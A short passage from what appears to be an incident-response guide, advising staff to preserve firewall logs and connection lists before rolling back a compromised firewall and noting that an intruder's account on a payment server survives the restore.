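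The rollback can also leave the intruder inside. If the guest created an account on the payment server, restoring the firewall does not remove it, and the intruder may have another way back in. Staff should save the firewall's logs and its list of open connections before restoring anything, because a restart can erase the only record of which machines the intruder contacted. If payments are still working, staff can block the guest network first and take the time to copy the logs and list.
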